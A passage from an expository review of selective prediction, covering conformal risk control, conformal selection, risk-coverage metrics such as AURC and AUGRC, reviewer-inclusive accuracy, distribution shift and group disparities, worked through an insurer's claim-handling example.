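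Angelopoulos instead considers the rule's stability, meaning how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the loss. If that change is at most β on average, running the method with a limit of α − β keeps the expected loss at or below α. The value of β depends on how far the threshold moves. When the scores rank cases well, the running error rate crosses the target once and continues away from it, so one case hardly shifts the threshold. If the error rate instead hovers around the target for a long stretch, one case can move the threshold from one end of that stretch to the other.

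One experiment compared three methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-152 network, 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among answered images. Conformal risk control without a correction gave an accuracy just below 90%. Adding the estimated correction, β = 0.006, raised it slightly above 90%. Learn then Test, set to 90% confidence, was the most conservative method, and its results varied more across the 100 resamplings.

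Learn then Test rejects more cases but gives a stronger guarantee. A rule that aims for 90% on average can fall below 90% for many calibration samples, while Learn then Test may do so for at most one in ten. For a one-off deployment with a single calibration sample, the extra rejections protect against falling below the target. The average matters more to someone who recalibrates often and cares about long-run results.

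The corrected method's guarantee is also not fully proven. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work. One of his formulas is wrong because it adds β directly to selective risk, although β is an average over all cases, including rejected ones. Among answered cases, the excess can be β divided by coverage, so a β of 0.6 percentage points can become 1.2 points at 50% coverage.

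Two other papers on the same loss make claims of different strength. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves only that the limit holds as the calibration sample grows, and recommends checking smaller samples by repeatedly splitting the data. *LEC* (2025) presents a finite-sample guarantee that assumes only exchangeability. If that guarantee means that an answered case has at most an α chance of being wrong, it conflicts with the example of the useless scores, where every answer has a 6% chance of being wrong. The asymptotic result is safer to rely on.

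### Releasing a batch of answers

If the insurer decides claims in batches, such as everything that arrived overnight, it can limit the expected share of wrong decisions in each released batch. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method for this, now known as conformal selection, motivated by hiring and drug discovery. A drug company wants a shortlist of molecules that are mostly active. The insurer's equivalent of an active molecule is a claim that the program decides correctly.

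Answering only when a conformal set contains a single label does not ensure that errors among answered cases stay below a target. In a dataset where 3% of molecules were active against HIV, about 80% of the molecules whose set contained only "active" were inactive when the sets had 90% coverage. With 99% coverage, more than 35% were still inactive.

Their method gives each new claim a p-value against the hypothesis that the program's answer is wrong. In its simplest form, this is:

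p = ( 1 + number of calibration claims that the program got wrong with the same or higher confidence ) / ( n + 1 )

A claim in band A gets a p-value of 5 / 1,001, or 0.5%. The p-values for bands B to E are 1.5%, 3.0%, 5.0% and 9.0%. Jin and Candès break ties at random, which makes the values slightly smaller. The insurer then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical way to limit false discoveries. In a batch of m claims with an error limit q, it finds the largest number k such that at least k claims have a p-value of at most q × k / m, and releases those claims.

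Suppose a batch has 100 claims in the usual proportions and q is 5%. Bands A to C contain 80 claims, so the cut-off for releasing them is 5% × 80 / 100, or 4.0%. Their highest p-value is 3.0%, so they pass. Adding band D would raise the cut-off to 4.5%, but its claims have a p-value of 5.0%, so the program answers only bands A to C, which make up 80% of the batch.

The result for one claim depends on the rest of the batch. If only 55 of the 100 claims happened to fall into bands A to C, the cut-off would be 2.75%, and the claims in band C would have to wait for a person. This is because the target limits the share of errors among answered claims, so a batch with fewer easy claims can include fewer doubtful ones.

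The guarantee is an average over calibration samples and batches, and a batch with nothing released counts as zero errors. It can therefore hold even when the scores are useless, because rarely releasing anything keeps the average low. With a batch of one, the guarantee caps the joint error rate, and as batches grow, it approaches a cap on selective risk.

Bai and Jin extend conformal selection to losses of any size, such as the money wasted on an inactive drug. For each new case they construct an e-value, a non-negative number E whose product with the unknown loss L averages at most 1. If the program answers only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from answering is never more than α × L × E, so it averages at most α per case received. To cap the average loss per answered case instead, the program can pass the e-values for a whole batch to a procedure like Benjamini-Hochberg. Researchers have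 since applied conformal selection to text from language models.

All of these methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration sample. They differ in what they limit and how firmly:

| Method | What stays below the limit | Kind of guarantee | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective risk | High probability over calibration samples | Independent cases; selective risk that rises as the threshold falls |
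| Learn then Test | Selective risk, or several error rates at once | High probability over calibration samples | Independent cases; thresholds and testing order fixed before seeing labels |
| Conformal risk control | Joint error rate, or another bounded loss | On average | Exchangeable cases; a loss that never rises as the threshold rises |
| Conformal risk control with a stability correction | Selective risk, through the rewritten loss | On average | Exchangeable cases; a correction at least as large as the true β |
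| Conformal selection | Expected share of errors in a released batch | On average, with empty batches counted as zero | Independent cases, or a suitable form of exchangeability |
| Conformal selection with e-values | Expected loss per case received or per case released | On average, with empty batches counted as zero | Exchangeable cases; a bounded loss |

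## How should a system that abstains be evaluated?

A certified threshold shows that a program meets one limit, but an insurer choosing between two programs also needs to know which is better. Accuracy on the answered cases is a poor guide, because any program with a useful confidence score can raise it by answering fewer cases. The insurer's program is right on 91.1% of all claims. If the same program answers only band A, it is right on 99% of the claims it answers, but staff must handle the other 600 of every 1,000 claims. A supplier could advertise the 99% without mentioning the claims left to staff.

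### The risk-coverage curve

The usual remedy is to plot selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The insurer's selective risk is 1.0% at 40% coverage, 2.2% at 65%, 3.6% at 80%, 5.4% at 90% and 8.9% at 100%. The program reaches the coverage levels in between by answering a random share of the tied claims in one band.

A program that abstained on claims at random would have a flat curve at 8.9%. With a perfect ordering, the curve would stay at zero up to 91.1% coverage and then climb to 8.9%. If one program's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better at any coverage. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many claims the insurer wants the program to answer.

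### One threshold or all of them

Traub and colleagues distinguish evaluating a deployed program from evaluating a new confidence score. A company runs a deployed program at one threshold, called the working point, and needs to know the error rate at that threshold. It can fix the coverage and report selective risk, or fix a target risk and report coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does for programs that identify molecules. A researcher who develops a new confidence score doesn't know which threshold its users will choose, and so needs a metric that measures performance across all thresholds.

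These evaluations can disagree. Suppose a rival program has bands of the same size and also makes 89 errors, with 2 in band A, 6 in B, 27 in C, 20 in D and 34 in E. Its selective risk is lower at 40% coverage (0.5%) and at 65% (1.2%), and its average over all coverage levels is 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the insurer's program. But at 80% coverage the rival makes 35 errors and the insurer's program makes 29. If a review costs £15 and an error £100, the rival's cheapest threshold costs £6,050 per 1,000 claims, compared with £5,900 for the insurer's program. The insurer should therefore keep its own program, although a researcher might reasonably publish the rival for its lower average selective risk.

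*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind in one of its experiments. According to the paper, a method can have a good average because it does best at 50–70% coverage, but still do worse at 80%.

### Four measures that cover every threshold

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. It is the average selective risk over all coverage levels c:

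AURC = ∫ selective risk(c) dc, from c = 0 to 1

The same researchers proposed the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from the classifier's own. For the insurer it is 2.0 points, the same as the average gap that Rabanser and Papernot measure. Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to leave only the quality of the ranking. For example, two classifiers whose scores are pure noise rank cases equally badly, but if one has an accuracy of 91.1% and the other 50%, their excess AURCs are 8.5% and 34.7%.

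The failure AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The insurer's 911 right and 89 wrong answers form 81,079 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 62,960 of them, and the two scores are equal in 10,009. The failure AUROC is therefore 67,964.5 / 81,079, or 0.838.

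Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, which averages the joint error rate instead of selective risk:

AUGRC = ∫ joint error rate(c) dc, from c = 0 to 1

They also show that it depends only on accuracy and the failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

To see why, draw two claims at random and set the threshold at the score of claim 2. AUGRC is the chance that the program then answers claim 1 and gets it wrong. The program can be wrong on both claims (0.79%) and rank claim 1 higher (half the time), which contributes 0.40%. Or it can be wrong on claim 1 and right on claim 2 (8.1%) but rank claim 1 higher (1 − 0.838, or 16.2%), which contributes 1.31%. The total is 1.71%, or 0.0171. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that two random cases are both wrong, or that one is wrong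 and ranks above the one that is right. That chance is twice the AUGRC, because it counts each pair in both orders.

The area gives the same result directly. Within each band the joint error rate rises in a straight line, so the area is the width of each band times the average rate across it:

40% × 0.2% + 25% × 0.9% + 15% × 2.15% + 10% × 3.9% + 10% × 6.9% = 1.71%

If the insurer picked its coverage at random, the program would therefore decide an average of 17 claims per 1,000 wrongly.

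| Measure | Insurer's program | Perfect ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Excess AURC | 2.0% | 0 | 8.5% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.838 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUGRC | 1.71% | 0.40% | 4.45% |

All three columns of figures assume the same 911 right and 89 wrong answers.

### Do confident errors count too much?

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because selective risk applies only to cases the program has already answered. A researcher comparing methods wants the joint error rate, which is the risk for any incoming case before the program decides whether to answer it.

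The difference affects how much each error counts. Selective risk divides by the number of answered cases, so a single error on the highest-ranked case makes it 100% at the first step, 50% at the next, 33% after that, and so on at every later step. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out that an error's weight in AURC is −ln(u), where u is the share of all cases ranked above it. Its weight in AUGRC is 1 − u, which the table doubles so that both sets of weights average 1.

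| Share of cases ranked above the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC (doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the insurer could rank the claims within band A, and one of the 4 errors there had the highest confidence of any claim, AURC would rise from 2.4% to about 3.0%, while AUGRC would rise only from 1.71% to 1.73%.

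Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as the failure AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier's own output.
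- It should work with error measures other than a simple count of mistakes.

By their analysis, only AUGRC meets all five. AURC violates the second and third. The failure AUROC ignores accuracy and can handle only answers that are simply right or wrong. Probability scoring rules, such as the Brier score, mix ranking with calibration and apply only to probabilities.

A small example shows how AURC can violate the second requirement. Programs P and Q each answer ten cases and rank their answers by confidence. P is wrong on the ones it ranks 1st and 10th, and Q on the ones it ranks 3rd, 5th and 8th. Q has lower accuracy (70% against 80%) and a lower failure AUROC (0.48 against 0.50), but a better AURC (0.26 against 0.30), because P's most confident answer is wrong. P has the better AUGRC (0.100 against 0.155), as it does accuracy and AUROC.

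But this is a violation only if we judge the ranking by the failure AUROC. Moving a wrong answer below a right one always lowers AURC, and so does correcting a wrong answer without changing the order. P and Q differ in several places, and whether P ranks better depends on how much a mistake at the top should count. Someone who plans to answer only the two most confident cases in ten would be right to choose Q, which gets both right. For a fixed classifier, AUGRC orders confidence scores exactly as the failure AUROC does, so a paper that compares several scores on one network gains no independent check by reporting both.

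In practice, a few ambiguous or wrongly labelled test images can make a good method rank lower under AURC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the "abstain" output of Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a score computed by switching off random parts of the network, but the other score had the better AURC. Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to about 27% coverage, and those four images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) also argue that the order among very confident cases usually means little, although AURC gives those cases extremely large weights.

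Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets, based on average ranks over 500 resampled test sets. In the appendix's rankings on the original test sets, the top three changed on only three datasets. Some changes were still large. For example, Deep Gamblers' "abstain" output moved from eighth to third on CIFAR-10. Even under AUGRC, no other score beat the plain softmax score in every experiment.

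### How many labelled cases does a comparison need?

Researchers estimate these areas from a sample, and the estimated weights in AURC are least certain for the top-ranked cases, where they are largest. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the formulas of Zhou and colleagues give the top-ranked case an estimated weight of 7.5 with a typical error of 1.3, and the middle case 0.69 with a typical error of 0.03. A larger sample doesn't make the top case's weight more certain, but it reduces that case's share of the total.

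Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate of AURC approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error of at most the order of √(ln n / n) for n cases. Its estimated weights are biased, but the bias shrinks with more data. They tested this by splitting the test sets of three image collections and one set of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases. As the batches grew, the usual estimate and a variant that replaces the sample weights with a logarithm both moved closer to the AURC of the full test set. SELE, a substitute proposed by Franc and colleagues, came out too low and did not reliably improve. Because the full test sets are themselves samples, the comparison shows more directly that the estimates agree across sample sizes than that they are close to the true AURC.

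Choosing between two programs can take many labels even if their predictions always agree. Suppose both predict "covered" for two claims, but one ranks claim X first and the other ranks claim Y first. Their accuracy is the same whether or not the claims are covered. But if exactly one claim turns out not to be covered, the program that ranked the other claim first has the better AUGRC. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels it takes to settle such a comparison. Labels for the cases where the programs disagreed settled every comparison of accuracy but none of the comparisons of AUGRC.

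In 96 of 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama could tell before reading any labels that 20% of them would not be enough to determine the winner. The smallest set of labels that determined the winner averaged 56–57% of the cases, and someone who doesn't know the labels in advance usually has to read more. With trained image classifiers, choosing the best confidence score took 68–91% of 10,000 labels, or 50–67% if differences in AUGRC of up to 0.0005 were ignored. These figures are for certainty about the winner on one fixed set of cases. A statistical comparison that accepts some chance of choosing wrongly could need fewer labels.

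Published areas may also differ because researchers compute them differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction of a study of language models solving maths problems, found that the original did not state the range of coverage behind its AURC. Two signals had an identical AURC of 0.311, which suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. But the original reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking, and stopping there would have given about 0.01. Because these clues conflicted, the reproduction reports both versions, and for one of its models a result held only with the shorter range. For the insurer, stopping at 80% coverage would cut the average selective risk from 2.4% to 1.6%.

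Combining results from several training runs raises a similar problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts, tests a separately trained and calibrated model on each, and reports the average of the five AURCs. It also pools the predictions into one curve but warns that the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average because the five models' confidence scores aren't on the same scale.

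### Measures that include the reviewer

All the measures so far stop at the rejection, but the insurer also cares whether the final decisions are right. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, developed measures for websites whose moderators can check only a fixed share of comments. The program sends that share, α, to a reviewer and decides the rest itself. Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy is the share of all final decisions that are right if the reviewer never makes a mistake:

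collaborative accuracy = program's accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed cases that the program would have got wrong. If the insurer's staff can review 200 claims in 1,000, they receive bands D and E, which contain 60 errors, so review efficiency is 30%. Collaborative accuracy is then 91.1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 97.1%. This equals 100% minus the joint error rate of 2.9%, because if the reviewers make no mistakes, the only errors left are in the claims the program decides itself.

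Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. In a study by Kivlichan and colleagues, about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would be right about 97.5% of the time. The study's standard model was right 96.3% of the time. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer Oracle-Model Collaborative AUC. An ordinary AUROC for this task is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless one, and researchers compute it by varying the score at which the program calls a comment toxic. The collaborative version is computed the same way, except that at every setting the reviewer corrects any mistakes in the reviewed comments. As originally defined, the measure ranks comments by toxicity, although Traub and colleagues describe it as a failure AUROC, which ranks right answers against wrong ones.

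Kivlichan and colleagues trained five kinds of model on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from news sites. They compared the common practice of reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores against reviewing those with scores closest to 50%. They tried review budgets from 0.1% to 20% of comments.

Sending the uncertain comments for review gave a higher collaborative AUROC throughout than sending the most toxic-looking ones. On the Wikipedia comments, this switch helped more than any change of model. The results for review efficiency were more mixed, because at large budgets the most toxic-looking comments contained more of the program's errors. The model that was best at flagging its own errors also didn't always give the best combined results. One method sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never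 the highest collaborative AUC, because its own predictions were weaker.

All these results come from computation with a reviewer who is always right, and Kivlichan and colleagues leave tests with real moderators to future work. If the reviewer gets a share e of the reviewed cases wrong, the formula becomes:

accuracy of final decisions = program's accuracy + α × (review efficiency − e)

With e at 10%, 95.1% of the insurer's final decisions are right, instead of 97.1%. The effect on comparisons matters more than this drop. Another review can never do harm if the reviewer is perfect, but if these staff reviewed the 250 claims in band B, they would replace the program's 10 errors with about 25 of their own.

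Assuming a perfect reviewer also hides any link between which cases are hard for the program and which are hard for people. If staff decide 45% of band E wrongly because the claims are ambiguous, reviewing that band adds 5 errors, even though it has the highest review efficiency. Sending staff the most uncertain cases could then work less well than sending them cases that the program often gets wrong but people find easy.

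### What a report should state

Evaluation should start with accuracy at full coverage, because it limits how much any confidence score can help. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from their symptoms. On the rarest diseases, the models' first suggestions were right at most 4.6% of the time. Even if a confidence score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the best model would have been right on only 46% of its answers at 10% coverage. A better score would therefore not have helped a hospital that needed 50% accuracy at that coverage.

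An evaluation report should include the whole risk-coverage curve, so that readers who can review more or fewer cases can find the point relevant to them. If it also gives an area measure, it should specify which one, the range of coverage, and how ties are treated. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC, and states that they were calculated at every possible number of answered images.

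An evaluation should report the threshold in use, the coverage and selective risk at that threshold, and an interval for the risk. At 80% coverage, the insurer's system made 29 errors in 800 answers, a selective risk of 3.6% with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 5.2%. The interval is valid only if the insurer chose the threshold without looking at those 800 outcomes.

An evaluation should also report coverage and selective risk separately for each group that matters. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the small models were right on about 40% of the less rare diseases, so an overall figure would have hidden how badly they did on the rarest. Results for small groups are uncertain, so they should come with intervals. If a region had 3 errors in 80 answered claims, its selective risk would be 3.8%, but the 95% interval would run from 0.8% to 10.6%.

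Finally, the report should state who handles the rejected cases and how it counts them. In the thyroid study, rejected images go to radiologists for separate review and don't count as correctly diagnosed, whereas collaborative accuracy counts every reviewed case as correct. For the insurer at 80% coverage, the same program could be reported as 77.1% right under the thyroid study's convention, 97.1% with a perfect reviewer, or 95.1% with staff who get one claim in ten wrong. If nobody has measured the reviewers' error rate on the rejected cases, the report should say so.

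## What happens when the data change or groups differ?

A certified threshold is only valid for cases like those in the calibration sample. If the mix of cases changes, the threshold can fail even though every score is still calibrated. Suppose that in the next 1,000 claims the insurer gets fewer easy claims and more middling ones, while the error rate in each band stays the same:

| Band | Error rate | Claims before | Errors before | Claims after | Errors after |
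|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 400 | 4 | 200 | 2 |
| B | 4% | 250 | 10 | 200 | 8 |
| C | 10% | 150 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| D | 20% | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| E | 40% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

With the threshold at 90%, the program still answers 800 claims, but it now gets 50 of them wrong instead of 29. Selective risk rises from 3.6% to 6.25%, above the 5% cap the insurer certified. Staff still receive 200 claims, so they couldn't detect the rise in errors from their workload.

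As long as the scores stay calibrated, the insurer can detect this change without new labels. The average score of the 800 answered claims is 93.75%, so the expected error rate is 6.25%. The program can get back to 5% by answering only bands A and B and half of band C, which lowers coverage to 60%. An insurer that uses Chow's rule doesn't need to move its threshold, because answering a claim in band C still costs £10 on average, less than the £15 cost of a review. The total bill does rise, from £5,900 to £8,000.

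### Reweighting old cases

Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in how common different inputs are, when the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. In that situation old labels are still useful, but some should count more than others. Each calibration case gets the weight:

w(x) = how common x is among new cases / how common x is among old cases

Band C used to hold 150 claims and now holds 400, so each of its old claims gets a weight of 400/150, or about 2.67. The weights are 0.5 for band A, 0.8 for B and 1 for D and E. The weighted errors in bands A to C are 4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 + 15 × 400/150 = 50, out of a weighted total of 800 answers. The insurer therefore gets the correct error rate, 50/800 = 6.25%, from its old labels.

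Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied these weights to conformal prediction. The ordinary method sorts the calibration scores and counts up to a position in the list, while the weighted method adds up the weights until they reach a share 1 − α of a total that includes the new case's weight. If the new case is so unusual that its weight exceeds a share α of the total, the prediction set contains every label. For example, if the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the error level α is 10%, this happens when the new case's weight is above 111.

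They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features each. In each of 5,000 random splits of the data, they created a shift by resampling the test cases so that some feature values became more common. The target was 90% set coverage.

| Method and test data | Average set coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction, no shift | 90.2% |
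| Ordinary conformal prediction, shifted data | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights, shifted data | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights, shifted data | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, the weight is p / (1 − p). This requires many new inputs but none of their labels. Logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible method, both gave 91.0%. The test was easy for logistic regression because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes. Random forests sometimes put p at exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped p at 0.99. The data also had only five features, and the weights are much harder to estimate for images or free text.

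Reweighting makes results less stable, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate. A common approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative. For the insurer's 800 answered calibration claims, it gives about 482.

Aldirawi and colleagues extend conformal risk control in the same way. They warn that errors in the estimated weights add to the error in the risk, and that capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. Bai and Jin include the weights in their e-values, so a designer can limit the average loss per released answer under covariate shift.

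None of these methods can help with a kind of case that the old data never contained. If the past claims included no battery fires, there is nothing to reweight. The methods also fail if the right answer for a given input changes. Suppose the insurer rewrites its policy to exclude slow leaks. The claim forms look the same, but the correct decision is now different for many of them, and the insurer can detect this only from new labels. A separate correction exists for label shift, where the classes become more or less common but cases within each class look the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits it to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

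### Adjusting the error level as labels arrive

If the insurer soon learns the right answer for each case, it can adjust its method without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error level after every case:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α(target) − err)

The value of err is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so the level stays steady when one set in ten misses.

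The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, however the data change. If the level falls below 0, the method returns every label and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, which means that misses and hits must roughly balance. After T cases, the miss rate differs from the target by at most:

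( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / ( T × γ )

where α₁ is the starting level. If the insurer starts at 10%, this comes to 181 / T. After 1,000 claims the miss rate could still be 18 points off target, and after 10,000 claims 1.8 points. A step size of 0.05 reduces the limit to 19 / T, but then a single miss cuts the error level from 10% to 5.5%, and the sets change size erratically.

A 90% coverage guarantee holds on average over many cases and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one. A useless method that returned every possible label for nine of every ten claims and an empty set for the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of the time.

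Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage. They plotted coverage over moving two-year windows for four of the stocks, chosen because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were random and independent, and the method also did well on the other eight stocks. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives guarantees for shorter periods and doesn't require the user to know the size of the shift.

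Stock prices suit this method because the true value arrives the next day. An insurer would find it harder to use, because it learns the right decision only for claims the system refers to a handler, and may never discover a wrong automatic decision unless the customer appeals or someone audits those decisions. Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method also controls set coverage, not selective risk.

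### Recent tests under shift

In the insurer's example the scores remain accurate, but real shifts often damage them too. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Its accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve, so abstaining separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Gogulapati explicitly makes no claim that the certified thresholds in *ShiftGuard* hold on shifted data.

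*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports how often certified thresholds fail for decision models built on small language models. For each target, it counts violations in 27 tests, each pairing a test environment with a training run. One version certifies its threshold on unshifted data with Learn then Test and applies a stricter threshold to inputs that look shifted. Another uses a single threshold from pooled calibration data.

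| Threshold | Coverage, 5% target | Violations, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target | Violations, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted data, stricter for flagged inputs | 1.4% | 0 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| Pooled data | 50.1% | 6 of 27 | 55.9% | 3 of 27 |

The first version avoids violations at the 5% target by answering almost nothing. At the 10% target, its selective risk averages only 6.2% despite the six failures, five of them in one training run. The researchers also removed the right answer from some questions, so that any answer was wrong. The two versions abstained on only 41% and 48% of these questions on average, with large differences between runs.

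*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from setting thresholds on one collection of long factual answers, LongFact, and testing them on another, FactScore. The trade-off between risk and coverage got worse, but the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones. These results are averages over several models, so some may have missed their targets.

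An insurer can't rely on an old certificate after a visible change in its claims. The safest response is to label a fresh sample and certify the threshold again. Reweighting is a reasonable stopgap if the inputs are simple and the rules haven't changed.

### When abstaining makes a group worse off

A threshold can also fail for one group while working well overall. Suppose 60 of the insurer's original 1,000 claims come from homes with flat roofs, whose policies exclude some storm damage. The program has learned that claims mentioning a storm are usually covered, so it gives wrong answers with high confidence on many of the flat-roof claims.

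| Claims answered | Flat roofs: errors / answers | Other homes: errors / answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 / 60 (28%) | 72 / 940 (7.7%) |
| Bands A to C | 10 / 30 (33%) | 19 / 770 (2.5%) |

With the threshold at 90%, the error rate rises for homes with flat roofs but falls by two thirds for other homes. The program abstains on half of the flat-roof claims and only 18% of the others. Its scores are calibrated over all claims, but not within the smaller group.

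Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this effect in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They chose five datasets where models were known to rely on misleading cues, and formed a group from each combination of label and cue. They raised the confidence threshold and followed the group that had the lowest accuracy when the model never abstained.

| Dataset | Cases | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group as abstention increased |
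|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Accuracy fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in background | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
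| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The X-ray case is the most worrying. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

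Jones and colleagues explain the effect using margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is 0 when the model rates two classes as equally likely. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the rest depends on how many cases have margins above τ and how many have margins below −τ.

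Suppose the margins of most cases follow a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of these cases at full coverage, and on 96% of those it answers with a threshold of 1. If a small group's margins follow the same curve centred on −0.5, the model's accuracy on that group falls from 31% at full coverage to 18% with the threshold. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero, and the model is confidently wrong on most of the group's remaining cases.

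They proved that for a common type of symmetric distribution, which includes the bell curve, more abstention always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Without symmetry, accuracy can fall even when it starts above 50%, as it does for the flat-roof customers, who start at 72%.

The groups start with different accuracies, so we should expect some disparity. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group than their imaginary counterparts. In the insurer's case, the imaginary model would be wrong on about 13% of its flat-roof answers, while the real one is wrong on 33%.

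The most successful fix was to train a better classifier with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy at full coverage more similar across groups, and abstaining then consistently helped the worst group too. But group DRO requires group labels for the training data, and an insurer may not have recorded which customers have flat roofs.

### Rejectors that take fairness into account

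A rejector can also look for unfair predictions directly. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, propose one called IFAC. It first searches past predictions for subgroups that get worse outcomes than otherwise similar people. In one of their illustrations, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with the same degree. If a new case falls into such a subgroup, IFAC compares the outcomes of the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. It then acts on both fairness and confidence:

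| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **No sign of unfairness** | Keep the prediction | Send to a person |
| **Signs of unfairness** | Send to a person | Reverse the prediction |

The person who gets the case also sees why IFAC flagged it. Lenders et al. report smaller gaps between groups in errors and favourable decisions among the cases that IFAC answers.

Reversing predictions is the weakest part of this design. IFAC reverses a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain, on the grounds that it is probably wrong. But if a two-class program is right on 60% of such cases, reversing them all makes it right on 40%. Reversal helps only if the scores are too high for that subgroup. Sending the case to a person would be safer. IFAC also reverses some predictions when rejecting them would miss the coverage target.

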